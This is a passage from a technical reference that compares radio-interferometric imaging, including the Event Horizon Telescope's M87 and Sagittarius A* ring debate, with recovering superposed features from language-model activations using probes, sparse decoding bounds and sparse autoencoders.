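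Closure phases lose the absolute position of any source, because they cannot distinguish a shift of the whole sky from a set of antenna phase errors. A shift by (a, b) multiplies every visibility by exp(−2πi(ua + vb)). Since u and v are differences between two antennas' coordinates, this factor splits into one phase per antenna, which is the form of a gain error.

N antennas measure N(N−1)/2 phases at once. Adding the same phase error to every antenna changes none of these measurements, so the antennas contribute only N−1 independent errors, and (N−1)(N−2)/2 independent closure phases remain. Five sites have 10 baselines and 10 triangles, but only 6 independent closure phases. The closure phases of the six triangles that include one chosen site determine those of the other four.

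A similar combination cancels errors in signal strength. For four antennas, the closure amplitude is

|V₁₂| |V₃₄| / (|V₁₃| |V₂₄|)

Each antenna's gain appears once in the numerator of a closure amplitude and once in the denominator, so it cancels. Five sites have 5 independent closure amplitudes and 6 independent closure phases, which leaves 11 quantities unaffected by the gains, out of the 20 real numbers in their visibilities. These quantities cannot determine total brightness, because doubling the brightness of the sky has the same effect on the visibilities as multiplying every gain by √2.

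The cancellation has other drawbacks. A closure phase combines the noise of three baselines. If each baseline has a signal ten times its noise, the uncertainty rises from about 6° for a single phase to about 10° for the closure phase. Errors that belong to a pair of antennas do not cancel, although *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) puts them at less than 2° in closure phase and 4% in closure amplitude. Closure quantities are also not linear in the brightness of the sky, so the proof that only one image has the highest entropy no longer holds. A program that fits them can therefore settle on an image that is only locally the best. One of the Event Horizon Telescope's programs blurs its image between rounds of fitting to reduce this risk.

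Closure phases can show that a source is asymmetric before anyone makes an image. A source that looks the same after half a turn, such as a uniform ring or disc, can only produce closure phases of 0° or 180°. M87 produced other values, so its emission is lopsided.

### Self-calibration

Astronomers often estimate the gains instead of fitting closure quantities alone. The usual procedure, self-calibration, alternates between the gains and the image:

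1. Choose a starting image, often a single point source.
2. Calculate the visibilities of that image and find the gains that best reconcile them with the measurements.
3. Divide each measured visibility by gᵢgⱼ* to correct it.
4. Make a new image from the corrected data and return to step 2.

When step 4 uses CLEAN, astronomers call this hybrid mapping. No choice of gains can change the closure quantities, so an image that contradicts them will never fit the data perfectly. But the gains can change everything else. With only two antennas, one adjustable phase can make the single measured phase agree with any starting image, and the corrected data then seem to confirm that image.

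An array of N antennas has N−1 adjustable phases and N(N−1)/2 measured ones, a ratio of 2/N. This is 7% for the 27 antennas of the Very Large Array and 40% for an array of five sites. If the starting image is wrong, the corrected phases shift towards that image's phases. The next image then keeps some of the wrong image's features, and the next set of gains is fitted to those features again.

### Four blind teams

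The Event Horizon Telescope observed M87 on four days in April 2017 with seven telescopes at five sites. General relativity predicts that a black hole casts a dark shadow inside a bright ring. Astronomers expected M87's shadow to be 19 to 38 microarcseconds (millionths of an arcsecond) across, depending on the black hole's mass and spin. The array's resolution was about 20 microarcseconds, so the image would be only a few resolution elements wide.

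Nobody had imaged any source at this wavelength with such an array before, so there was nothing to compare the result with. The collaboration worried that its members would influence each other into making the same mistake, so it formed four teams. For seven weeks, each team worked without telling the other teams what its images showed or which data looked unreliable. Two teams used regularised maximum likelihood, which minimises the misfit to the data plus penalties, and two mainly used CLEAN.

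All four teams produced a ring about 40 microarcseconds across, brighter in the south. The ring's thickness and how brightness was distributed around it varied considerably, partly because the teams' values for the total brightness of the compact source ranged from 0.42 to 0.94 janskys. Keeping the teams apart prevented them from influencing each other, but it could not reveal an error in the measurements or assumptions they shared.

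### Choosing settings on synthetic sources

In the second stage, the collaboration replaced the teams' judgement with three scripted programs and a systematic search over their settings:

1. Design four synthetic sources: a ring 44 microarcseconds across, a crescent of the same diameter, a disc 70 microarcseconds across, and two blobs 32 microarcseconds apart. Choose them so that the strengths of their visibilities resemble M87's, including its two deep minima.
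2. Simulate observations of each source with the real coverage, and add noise and random gain errors.
3. Reconstruct the synthetic sources and M87 with every combination of settings, such as window size, total brightness and the weight of each penalty.
4. Discard any combination whose M87 image fits the closure quantities poorly on any day, with a mean squared misfit of at least twice the level expected from noise.
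5. Keep a remaining combination only if its errors on the synthetic sources are, on average, smaller than those from blurring the true images to the array's resolution.
6. Examine the M87 images that the surviving settings produce, and use the best-performing combination for each program's main images.

| Program | Method | Combinations tried | Combinations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP | CLEAN | 1,008 | 30 |
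| eht-imaging | Regularised maximum likelihood | 37,500 | 1,572 |
| SMILI | Regularised maximum likelihood | 10,800 | 529 |

The CLEAN images tended to fail step 4 until the collaboration allowed an extra 10% error in each visibility. With the best settings, all three programs produced a ring about 40 microarcseconds in diameter on all four days.

Settings that reproduce a synthetic ring well might impose a ring on every source. To check this, the collaboration repeated the selection with one source left out. When it chose settings using only the ring, the crescent and the two blobs, all three programs still reconstructed the disc as a disc. This is good evidence that the programs could distinguish compact shapes despite the sparse coverage.

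The test is weaker for wide sources, because all four synthetic sources were at most about 70 microarcseconds across. The collaboration argued that a bright, compact feature further out would make the visibilities vary in ways that a small image could not fit. It also cautioned that the surviving images do not form a probability distribution, since they depend on the settings it tried.

### A ring or a sidelobe?

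Miyoshi, Kato and Makino reanalysed the public data in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2022) and found no ring. They reported a bright core with a knot about 33 microarcseconds away, another feature further west, and a jet a few thousand microarcseconds long. They used hybrid mapping with a single point as the starting image, and searched a much wider field than the collaboration had.

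They argued that the ring was an artefact. Its diameter matches the distance from the central peak of the dirty beam to the first sidelobe, and the array lacked baselines with a stripe spacing of about 40 microarcseconds. In their view, this gap and the narrow window together created the ring. They also reported making similar rings from simulated observations of a single point. Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2024), in *Black hole ring images from PSF structures*, extended the comparison to Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy:

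| | M87 | Sagittarius A\* |
|---|---|---|
| Reported ring diameter (microarcseconds) | 42 ± 3 | 51.8 ± 2.3 |
| Distance from central peak to first sidelobe (microarcseconds) | 46 | 49.1 |
| Strength of first sidelobe, relative to central peak | 70% | 49% |
| Predicted shadow diameter (microarcseconds) | 37.6 or 21.3, depending on the mass estimate | About 50 |

Sidelobes this strong, far above the usual 1% to 10%, are a serious problem because the coherence condition from the section on CLEAN is not met even for two point sources. But the match in size cannot settle the question, because the ring diameters also agree with the predicted shadow sizes, at least for the larger estimate of M87's mass.

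In a more direct test, the collaboration's programs did not turn the disc or the two blobs into rings. Miyoshi and colleagues object that these simulations checked how well the programs recovered the input images but not whether they recovered the input noise.

In June 2022 the collaboration replied on its website, attributing Miyoshi, Kato and Makino's result to "a flawed understanding of EHTC data and its methods". They quote the reply in *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (2022). The collaboration said that rings appear under a broad range of assumptions, including those about the size of the field, and that the data do not constrain the large-scale jet. It also cited four independent reanalyses that had recovered a ring.

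Miyoshi and colleagues dispute that these analyses were independent. They write that Lockhart and Gralla started from a ring, that Patel and colleagues ran the collaboration's software, and that Arras and colleagues used essentially the same method as the collaboration. Carilli and Thyagarajan used hybrid mapping and, according to Miyoshi and colleagues, obtained a ring when they started from a ring or a disc, but not when they started from one point, two points or a broad Gaussian.

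Rerunning the same software checks that others can reproduce a result, but it cannot show that the method is sound. Carilli and Thyagarajan's result shows how much hybrid mapping with so few sites depends on the starting image. This equally weakens the case for a ring obtained by starting from a ring and for the critics' image, which started from a point.

The disagreement over field size is harder to dismiss. The collaboration's CLEAN program tried windows 40 to 100 microarcseconds across, and only those between 60 and 90 passed the selection. Miyoshi and colleagues reason that if the data barely constrain wider emission, a compact image might fit them even when the true source is wide. They asked the collaboration to simulate sources with bright features spread over a larger region.

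### Sagittarius A\*: rings and non-rings

The collaboration met more ambiguity when it imaged Sagittarius A\* with data from the same month. This black hole is about a thousandth as massive as M87's, and the gas around it changes within minutes to hours. The source therefore changes while the array collects measurements as the Earth turns. Gas between the black hole and the Earth also scatters the signal and blurs the image.

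Five teams worked separately on these data in the second half of 2019. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results III* (2022) reports that the teams were not comfortable submitting only one image each, so the organisers asked for three. Many of the images showed a ring about 50 microarcseconds across, but some did not. One team submitted two images of rings with their brightest parts in different places and a third image with no ring. The images with rings did not fit the data noticeably better than those without.

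The collaboration then ran a larger survey with seven synthetic sources that varied over time: three rings, two discs, a point and a pair of points. To reduce the influence of the starting image, the CLEAN program tried starting self-calibration from a small Gaussian, several discs and several rings, and kept the start whose result best matched the closure phases.

Before selection, rings made up 91%, 84% and 60% of the images from the three programs. When only the settings that performed well on the synthetic sources were kept, the shares were 95%, 97% and 98%. About 3% of the selected images were not rings but still fitted the data acceptably.

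The simulations help to interpret these shares:

| Source | Share of selected images with a ring |
|---|---|
| Real data, Sagittarius A\* | 97% |
| Two simulated black holes with a ring | 95% and 96% |
| Synthetic point | 9% |
| Synthetic pair of points | Less than 1% |

The real data therefore behave like a ring and not like the point or the pair of points. This argument is much stronger than goodness of fit, but it excludes only alternatives that resemble the sources tested. The 9% for a single point supports part of the critics' case, since it shows that the programs sometimes create a false ring with this coverage.

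None of these shares is the probability that Sagittarius A\* is a ring. In one simulation, the position that one program most often gave for the ring's brightest part was wrong. A fourth program, which samples images according to their probability, found only rings in the 7 April data after correcting for scattering. In the 6 April data, which had poorer coverage, it mostly found a distorted ring or none, but it found clear rings when the two days' data were combined. The collaboration calls the evidence for a ring "compelling" but accepts that it cannot completely rule out another shape.

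### What more telescopes have settled

If sidelobes had created M87's ring, a different set of baselines should have changed it. A telescope in Greenland joined the array in 2018, adding new baselines. *Origin of the ring ellipticity in the black hole images of M87\* (2025)* gives a ring diameter of 43.3 (+1.5, −3.1) microarcseconds for that year, which agrees with the 2017 value. The brightest part of the ring had moved by about 30°, as astronomers expect if turbulent gas surrounds a black hole whose mass stays the same.

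The 2021 observations added Kitt Peak in Arizona and NOEMA in France, though the dish in Mexico did not take part. Akiyama, Albentosa-Ruíz and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon-scale variability of M87\*, from 2017–2021 EHT observations*, processed the data with two calibration programs and seven imaging programs. They found a ring in all three years, with a diameter of 43.9 ± 0.6 microarcseconds. This makes it much less likely that the ring is an artefact of the 2017 coverage, but does not rule this out, because most of the telescopes were the same each year and the dirty beam only partly changed.

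In *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87* (2026), Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues used only closure quantities, so they had no gains to estimate and no starting image to choose by hand. They trained a diffusion model on images unrelated to astronomy and applied it to eight days of data from 2017, 2018 and 2021, with fields of view 128, 225 and 450 microarcseconds wide. They found a compact, ring-like source on every day, with an average diameter of 42.2 ± 1.5 microarcseconds.

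The ring was less clear in a few reconstructions from days with poorer data, but on the best day of each year it did not depend on the size of the field. Lai and colleagues therefore suggest that sparse or poor data caused the sensitivity to field size that Miyoshi and colleagues showed with the observations of 5 April 2017.

This is the strongest answer so far to the objection about starting images, but its widest field is still far narrower than the one the critics searched. The method also relies on a diffusion model, and Morales and colleagues found such a model badly overconfident with this array's coverage. Thyagarajan also co-wrote one of the four disputed reanalyses, so the two studies are not entirely independent. Lai and colleagues obtained a similar diameter, 42.3 ± 1.1 microarcseconds, by fitting simple shapes to the closure quantities, but they included a ring among those shapes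 from the start, so their fit measures the size of a ring without testing whether there is one.

Even if the ring is real, its width and the darkness of its centre remain uncertain. Both vary with the imaging method, and Lai and colleagues conclude that the published values probably do not describe the source itself.

The new telescopes have also produced evidence of the jet that the 2017 images lacked. Georgiev, Tiede and colleagues (2026), in *Locating the missing large-scale emission in the jet of M87*, used triangles in which two telescopes stand close together and the third is far away. For a compact source, the closure phase of such a triangle is almost zero. Faint emission spread over a wider area changes it to about

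−2π u·C

where u is the short baseline and C is the source's centre of brightness relative to the compact part. Two of the telescopes in Chile are about two million wavelengths apart, so a centre 1,000 microarcseconds away changes the closure phase by at most 3.5°.

From the 2021 data, Georgiev and colleagues place the centre of the extended emission about 1,000 microarcseconds north-west of the ring, towards the jet that other telescopes detect at longer wavelengths. The 2017 and 2018 data only weakly favoured that direction. M87 can therefore have both a compact ring and extended emission that the first images left out. The measurement gives the emission's average position but not its shape, so it cannot confirm the detailed jet in the critics' image.

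## Reading features from activations when their directions are known

Suppose researchers know the dictionary A in the model h = Az, as they do in toy models, and want to find the feature values z behind a single activation h. In superposition, h is a compressed measurement of z, so different combinations of features can produce the same activation, and knowing A isn't enough to tell them apart. In trained networks, researchers also have to estimate A, which makes recovering z harder.

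### Three directions in a plane

A small example has three features in two dimensions, with unit directions 120° apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2), a₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The three directions add up to zero, so the pattern (1, 1, 1) gives an activation of zero. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses these directions to store the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. A dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), and a salmon pink, (1, 2/3, 2/3), then give the same activation, (1/3, 0).

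This layer is equivalent to a very small telescope observing a sky of three pixels. Apart from a sign, the two numbers in h are the real and imaginary parts of V₁, and the missing measurement is the total brightness V₀. Positivity alone cannot determine the answer, as with the four-pixel sky when V₀ was missing.

Sparsity and positivity together do determine the feature values, because only one list with no negative values and at most two non-zero values fits each activation. Subtracting the smallest entry of any fitting list from all three entries gives this list. It also has the smallest ℓ1 norm of all the non-negative lists that fit, so ℓ1 minimisation with a positivity constraint returns it. If values could be negative, a limit of two active features would not guarantee a unique list, since (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same activation.

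The next layer of a network has a simpler operation available. It takes weighted sums of the activation, adds a constant to each, called a bias, and applies an activation function. The usual choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the decoder ReLU(AᵀAz + b), which comes from Anthropic's toy models of superposition. Because Az = h, this decoder takes the inner product of the activation with each feature's direction, adds the biases b, and removes negative results. With b = 0, the example gives:

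| True values | Inner products | ReLU output | ℓ1 with positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (1, 0.4, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With one active feature, all the cross-talk is negative and ReLU removes it. With two, each reduces the other's reading, and a feature less than half as strong as the other disappears. A bias of ½ would correct the second row, but it would also turn (1, 0, 0) into (1.5, 0, 0) and give every feature a reading of ½ when none was active. No decoder can distinguish the last row from the case where all features are absent, because the activation is the same.

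Negative biases help when some overlaps between directions are positive. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with 50 features in 25 dimensions, arranged so that the inner product of any two directions is 1/7 or −1/7. With six active features of value 1, the reading for an inactive feature can be as high as 6/7, so they subtract 6/7 from every reading. In their example, all six active features stay above zero and no others do.

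Other sets of six could fail, because a present feature can read as low as 1 − 5/7 = 2/7. For this dictionary, their theorem guarantees success for every combination of up to three active features. With three active, an absent feature reads at most 3/7 and a present one at least 5/7. With four, both limits are 4/7, which leaves no gap between them. The coherence condition from the section on CLEAN, (2k − 1)μ < 1, gives the same limit of three for orthogonal matching pursuit.

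### How wide a layer each decoder needs

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation h is a linear function of the feature values z, so h = Az. Linear accessibility also requires that, for each feature, a fixed weighted sum of the activation's entries gives the feature's value to within an error ε. They ask how many dimensions d a layer needs if it has m features and must handle every input with at most k of them active.

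If features only need to be represented linearly, the sparse-recovery theorems apply, and a width of order k log(m/k) is enough with a suitable dictionary. Garg and colleagues prove that linear accessibility needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k), and that order k² log m is enough.

In the proof of sufficiency, A has random entries of ±1/√d, and each feature is read by taking the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction. The result is the feature's true value plus cross-talk from the other active features. If every overlap between two directions is smaller than ε/k, the cross-talk from k features is smaller than ε. A random dictionary meets this condition when d is of order (k²/ε²) log m.

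The lower bound has to cover every possible dictionary, and also readout directions that differ from the feature directions. Put the readout directions in the columns of a matrix B. The m by m matrix BᵀA then lists how strongly each readout responds to each feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d. The argument has four steps:

1. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, some readout therefore responds to a wrong feature by more than ε/k.
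2. The same is true within every group of m/(4k + 1) features, because the part of BᵀA that belongs to the group also has rank at most d.
3. If every group of this size contains an interfering pair, Turán's theorem from graph theory implies that there are many such pairs overall. At least one readout must then have 2k interfering features.
4. At least k of those features push the reading in the same direction. An input with exactly these k features active gives an error larger than ε, although the feature that the readout should measure is absent.

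The width must still be nearly quadratic when the readout has a bias and an activation function. Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to features that are either 0 or 1, where the readout only has to be above a threshold when the feature is present and below it otherwise. An increasing activation function keeps readings in the same order, so it cannot separate inputs that no threshold could separate. The result covers any single layer of this form, including the encoder of a ReLU sparse autoencoder.

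For k = 50 and m = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and using natural logarithms, the width for sparse decoding, k log(m/k), is about 500. A width of k² log m, about 35,000, is sufficient for linear decoding. The expression in the lower bound for linear decoding gives about 6,300, so the gap between linear and sparse decoding is large by either figure. At these sizes, the lower bound for reading values applies only if the permitted error is above 0.79, but the threshold version does apply.

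In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison for 100 active features and get 920 against 20,000. They note that a typical layer width of 4,096 lies between the two.

The missing constants can be large. In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that sparse recovery began to succeed at a width of about 2k log(m/k), or about 1,000 for k = 50. With its constants included, the random construction for linear readout needs about 640,000 dimensions to guarantee errors below ½ with 99% probability. That number comes from one simple proof, and better dictionaries may need far fewer dimensions.

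A researcher with a sparse decoder might therefore recover features that the network's next layer cannot read in one step. Several layers together could read more than one layer can. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, notes that transformers can in principle perform iterative sparse decoding, but considers it unknown to what extent language models do so.

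### Worst cases and typical inputs

In other results from 2026, linear readout needs a width of only order k log m. This is consistent with the quadratic bound because the two guarantees cover different sets of inputs.

In a well-spread dictionary, each active feature adds an error of about 1/√d to the reading of another feature. If all k errors have the same sign, they add up to k/√d, and d must grow in proportion to k² to keep the total small. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and total about √(k/d), so d only needs to grow in proportion to k.

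At Gemma-2-2B's width of 2,304, the worst-case error with 50 active features of value 1 would be 1.04, about as large as the signal, while the typical error would be 0.15. But with a million features, random errors of this typical size would lift about 340 absent features above a threshold of ½, far more than the 50 that are present. The factor log m in the bounds is needed to keep all the absent features below the threshold at once.

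Vompa fixes the set of k active features and draws the directions at random. Without noise, every reading is then within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

For k = 50, m = 1,000,000, ε = ½ and δ = 1%, this gives about 7,600 dimensions, compared with the 640,000 above for a guarantee that covers every combination at once. The weaker guarantee applies to each signal separately, but a network uses a single dictionary for all its inputs. Averaged over random dictionaries, at most 1% of combinations fail, but we can't tell from the theorem which ones.

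Ivanitskiy and colleagues instead fix the dictionary and activate each feature at random, independently and with the same probability. If the directions are spread evenly and have low coherence, the ReLU decoder finds exactly the active features with high probability when up to order d/log m are active. They can guarantee recovery for every possible combination only up to order √d active features, even with the most evenly spaced dictionaries.

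| Decoder | Dictionary | Inputs covered | Order of the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | Suitable, such as random | Every k-sparse list | k log(m/k) is sufficient |
| Linear | Best possible | Every k-sparse list | At least (k²/log k) log(m/k); k² log m is sufficient |
| Linear, bias and ReLU | All overlaps equal in size | Every set of up to k features | k² |
| Linear, bias and ReLU | Evenly spread, low coherence | Most random sets of about k features | k log m is sufficient |
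| Linear | Random | One fixed set of k features | k log m is sufficient |

Real text falls between random and worst-case inputs because features do not occur independently. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often appear together and may have similar directions. If so, their cross-talk strengthens both readings when both are present. In "Christmas in July", the same overlap could make "December" seem present when it is not.

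### Testing a particular dictionary

These theorems describe the best dictionaries or random ones, not the dictionary of a given network. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give an exact test for any known dictionary. No threshold on a weighted sum can detect a feature if some average of activations with the feature equals an average of activations without it. For features that are 0 or 1, a linear program finds the smallest number of active features at which these averages can be equal. In the 120° example that number is three, because (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) give the same activation.

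They also derive the readout with the least cross-talk. It keeps the response to feature i at 1 and minimises the sum of the squared responses to all the others. The solution is

w = (AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ/ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ = aᵢᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ

and the remaining squared cross-talk is 1/ℓᵢ − 1. For three directions at 120°, ℓᵢ is 2/3 and w is simply aᵢ. The formula is that of the Capon beamformer, which engineers use to combine the signals from an array of sensors so that it receives one direction and suppresses the rest. Here, then, array processing and interpretability share an exact solution.

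Borobia and colleagues applied a faster, less precise version of the test to 40 published matrices, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, treating their columns as the feature directions. In every matrix, at least one feature was certain to become undetectable with somewhere between 13 and 45 features active. Random dictionaries of the same shape reached that point with 4 to 40 more features active, so assuming random directions would be too optimistic for these matrices. These results describe the worst case for one feature, so they do not show that linear readout usually fails.

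Low average cross-talk does not guarantee that a decoder can tell features apart. A dictionary that lists the same d perpendicular directions twice has the lowest average cross-talk possible for its size, but no decoder can distinguish two features that share a direction.

### What a probe can show

Researchers can read one named feature without the whole dictionary. They can collect activations for inputs with and without the feature, label them, and fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum that predicts the label. A k-sparse probe uses at most k of the activation's d numbers, called neurons, to test whether a few neurons are enough. Here k limits the number of neurons in the probe, not the number of active features.

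Shi and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues fitted k-sparse probes for more than a hundred properties in the Pythia family of language models. In the middle layers, they found single neurons that detect contexts such as French text. Removing one French neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron can therefore detect a property well even if the model barely depends on it.

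A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the network computed the property for a purpose. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that suitable random one-layer networks, without any training, make every pairwise AND of their input features linearly readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. To show that a trained network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and observe the effect on the network's behaviour.

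A probe also need not point in the same direction as its feature. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The probe (1, −4/3) reads the first feature perfectly, because it gives 1 for the first direction and 0 for the second, but it points 53° away from the first direction. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries in which each feature's probe is almost perpendicular to its direction and all the features point in nearly the same direction. Such extreme cases require long vectors, because if feature and probe vectors have length 1 and the readout error is small, each probe must point in nearly the same direction as its feature.

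Probes can also learn a shortcut. If feature 1 always occurs with feature 2 in the training data, a probe for feature 1 can score well by detecting feature 2, and then fail when feature 1 occurs with feature 3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations by withholding some feature combinations from training. On the withheld combinations, ℓ1 minimisation with the true dictionary gave about 97% accuracy at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, while linear probes reached about 83% with up to 500 features. The activations therefore contained the information, and the probes' lower accuracy came from their fixed linear readout.

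For the same reason, a failed linear probe does not show that a feature is absent. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a single number, h = z₁ − z₂, stores two features that are each 0 or 1. If each is active independently with probability p, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU decoder reads the first feature from positive values of h and the second from negative ones. It errs only when both are active, and for p = 1% it explains 99% of each feature's variance.

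### Maximum entropy for feature values

Maximum entropy is another possible way to choose among the lists z that fit an activation. The following calculation is this reference's own and not a published result. Maximise −Σᵢ zᵢ ln zᵢ among the non-negative lists with Az = h, using a list λ with one multiplier for each dimension. The solution is

z = D exp(Aᵀλ), with D = 1/e ≈ 0.37

This has the same form as a maximum entropy image, with Aᵀλ in place of the band-limited function and D as the default value of every feature.

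For the activation (1/3, 0) in the 120° example, the second and third values are equal and the first is larger by 1/3. The three directions sum to zero, so the entries of Aᵀλ also sum to zero and the product of the three values is D³. These conditions give the entropy solution z ≈ (0.62, 0.28, 0.28), whereas ℓ1 minimisation with positivity gives (1/3, 0, 0). Both fit the activation exactly, but the entropy solution has two active features that are zero in the ℓ1 solution.

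In imaging, the overall scale of a uniform default makes no difference once the data include the total brightness. Here the data do not fix the total, because the invisible pattern (1, 1, 1) changes it, so the scale of the default matters:

| Default for every feature | Maximum entropy solution |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1.23, 0.90, 0.90) |
| 0.37 | (0.62, 0.28, 0.28) |
| 0.1 | (0.38, 0.05, 0.05) |
| 0.01 | (0.335, 0.002, 0.002) |

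As the default shrinks, the solution approaches the ℓ1 answer. If researchers knew that the values summed to 1/3, only (1/3, 0, 0) would fit, and entropy would return it. They will rarely know this sum for a real activation, but they could set each feature's default to its average value over many inputs, which would be small for rare features. They would still need a threshold to decide which features are active, because an exponential is never exactly zero. The sparse answer can also be worse. If the true values were (1, 2/3, 2/3), ℓ1 would miss two active features, and entropy with a default of 1 would come closest of the solutions above.

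## Recovering features when their directions are unknown

Researchers studying a trained network know neither the dictionary A nor the feature values z in h = Az, as if astronomers had to learn their telescope's response from its images. Self-calibration adds only one unknown complex number per antenna, while a dictionary of 73,728 directions for Gemma-2-2B has about 170 million unknown entries.

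Fitting the activations does not determine the feature directions in A, even with many inputs. If A and z fit every activation, so do AR⁻¹ and Rz for any invertible matrix R. Sparsity has to rule out these alternatives, and it often can, because most choices of R mix the features and make Rz less sparse than z.

### Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

The standard objective adds a sparsity penalty to the error:

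minimise Σᵢ (‖hᵢ − Azᵢ‖₂² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁)

The sum runs over all the collected activations, the minimisation is over both A and the lists zᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every column of A must have length 1. Otherwise, as Dorrell (2026) explains in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, scaling A up and the zᵢ down would reduce the penalty without changing the fit. Classical algorithms alternate between solving the sparse problem for every activation with A fixed and improving A with the feature values fixed.

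Solving an optimisation problem for each of billions of activations is slow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that step with a formula, the encoder, and learns it together with the dictionary:

z = σ(Wₑh + bₑ)
ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation, and the columns of W_d are the learned dictionary. Researchers call the entries of this z "latents" to distinguish them from the network's true features. The function σ makes the latents sparse. With ReLU, the training objective includes the ℓ1 penalty, and the number of active latents varies between inputs. With TopK, the encoder keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses k and needs no penalty.

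### What a single encoder pass loses

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as amortised sparse inference, in which one learned formula replaces a separate optimisation for each input. The formula gives the best sparse answer only if it is expressive enough and trained well enough. The previous section's example of three directions 120° apart shows that a standard encoder is not expressive enough.

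Suppose that no feature is negative, at most two are active, and the decoder already has the true directions. Write the activation as (x, y). If features 1 and 2 are active, solving the equations gives z₁ = x + y/√3. If features 1 and 3 are active, z₁ = x − y/√3. One formula covers both cases and also gives zero when feature 1 is absent:

z₁ = ReLU(x + |y|/√3)

A standard encoder computes the ReLU of a weighted sum of x and y plus a constant. No choice of weights can produce |y|, so the encoder must be wrong for some inputs. One extra layer would be enough, because |y| = ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y).

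O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove the general result that a one-pass encoder cannot recover every sparse list if there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active at once. This holds even when the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, because the readings Wₑh fill only d of the m dimensions that the latents span, and applying the same simple function to each reading cannot make up for this. In experiments on synthetic data, more powerful encoders inferred the feature values substantially better with little extra computation. Researchers can also replace the encoder with an algorithm such as matching pursuit, which finds each sparse list using the trained decoder.

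### What uniqueness requires

Even a perfect solver might return the wrong dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions that rule this out.

The condition on the dictionary is that two different k-sparse lists never produce the same activation. Equivalently, every set of 2k columns must be linearly independent. The spark of a matrix is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, so the dictionary's spark must exceed 2k. The 120° dictionary has a spark of 3, because its three columns add up to zero but no two are parallel. It therefore meets the condition only for k = 1.

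The data must also contain enough different combinations of features. If only one feature is active at a time, every activation lies on one of m lines through the origin, and one activation from each line is enough to find all the directions. If two are active at a time, each pair of features spans a plane, and the direction of feature 1 is the line where the plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3. Hillar and Sommer prove a lemma that extends this reasoning to larger k.

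If a dictionary meets the spark condition, k + 1 random activations from each combination of k features determine it, up to the order and scale of its columns. With 100 features and k = 3 there are 161,700 combinations, so 646,800 activations suffice. With 73,728 features and k = 50, the same formula gives more than 10¹⁸⁰. Fewer may be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

If the conditions hold, any method that reconstructs the data exactly, using the right number of columns and at most k active features, has found the true dictionary. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, cite a related result by Song and colleagues that a TopK autoencoder with exact sparsity and zero error satisfies the spark condition. In practice, autoencoders leave some error, and researchers have to guess both k and the number of features.

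### Features that always occur together

Suppose a network has one feature for trees and another for sidewalks, with directions a₁ and a₂, and both are active with the same value z₁ in every collected text. Their joint contribution to the activation is z₁(a₁ + a₂). Replacing the directions with a₁ + c and a₂ − c, for any vector c, would give the same activations, so c corresponds to an invisible distribution. The data determine only the sum a₁ + a₂, and a sparse method will store this sum as one direction because that uses one latent instead of two.

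If researchers suspect that a single latent combines the features for trees and sidewalks, they can add texts that mention a tree without a sidewalk, much as astronomers add a baseline. Adding more texts that mention both does not help separate the features.

A one-sided version of this problem is common. For example, a text about dogs is always about animals. Suppose that the "dog" and "animal" directions are perpendicular and both features have the value 1. The true list has an ℓ1 norm of 2. A single direction halfway between them reproduces the activation with one value of √2, or about 1.41, so the ℓ1 penalty is lower with a single latent for "dog and animal". The "animal" latent can then stay inactive on text about dogs, an effect called feature absorption. In feature splitting, narrower latents replace the broad one altogether as the autoencoder grows.

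Dorrell proves that at an optimum of the ℓ1 objective, no latent is active only when another is active. The missing "animal" latent is therefore a consequence of the method, and is not evidence that the network lacks a general feature for animals.

### Wrong answers from the autoencoder's own objective

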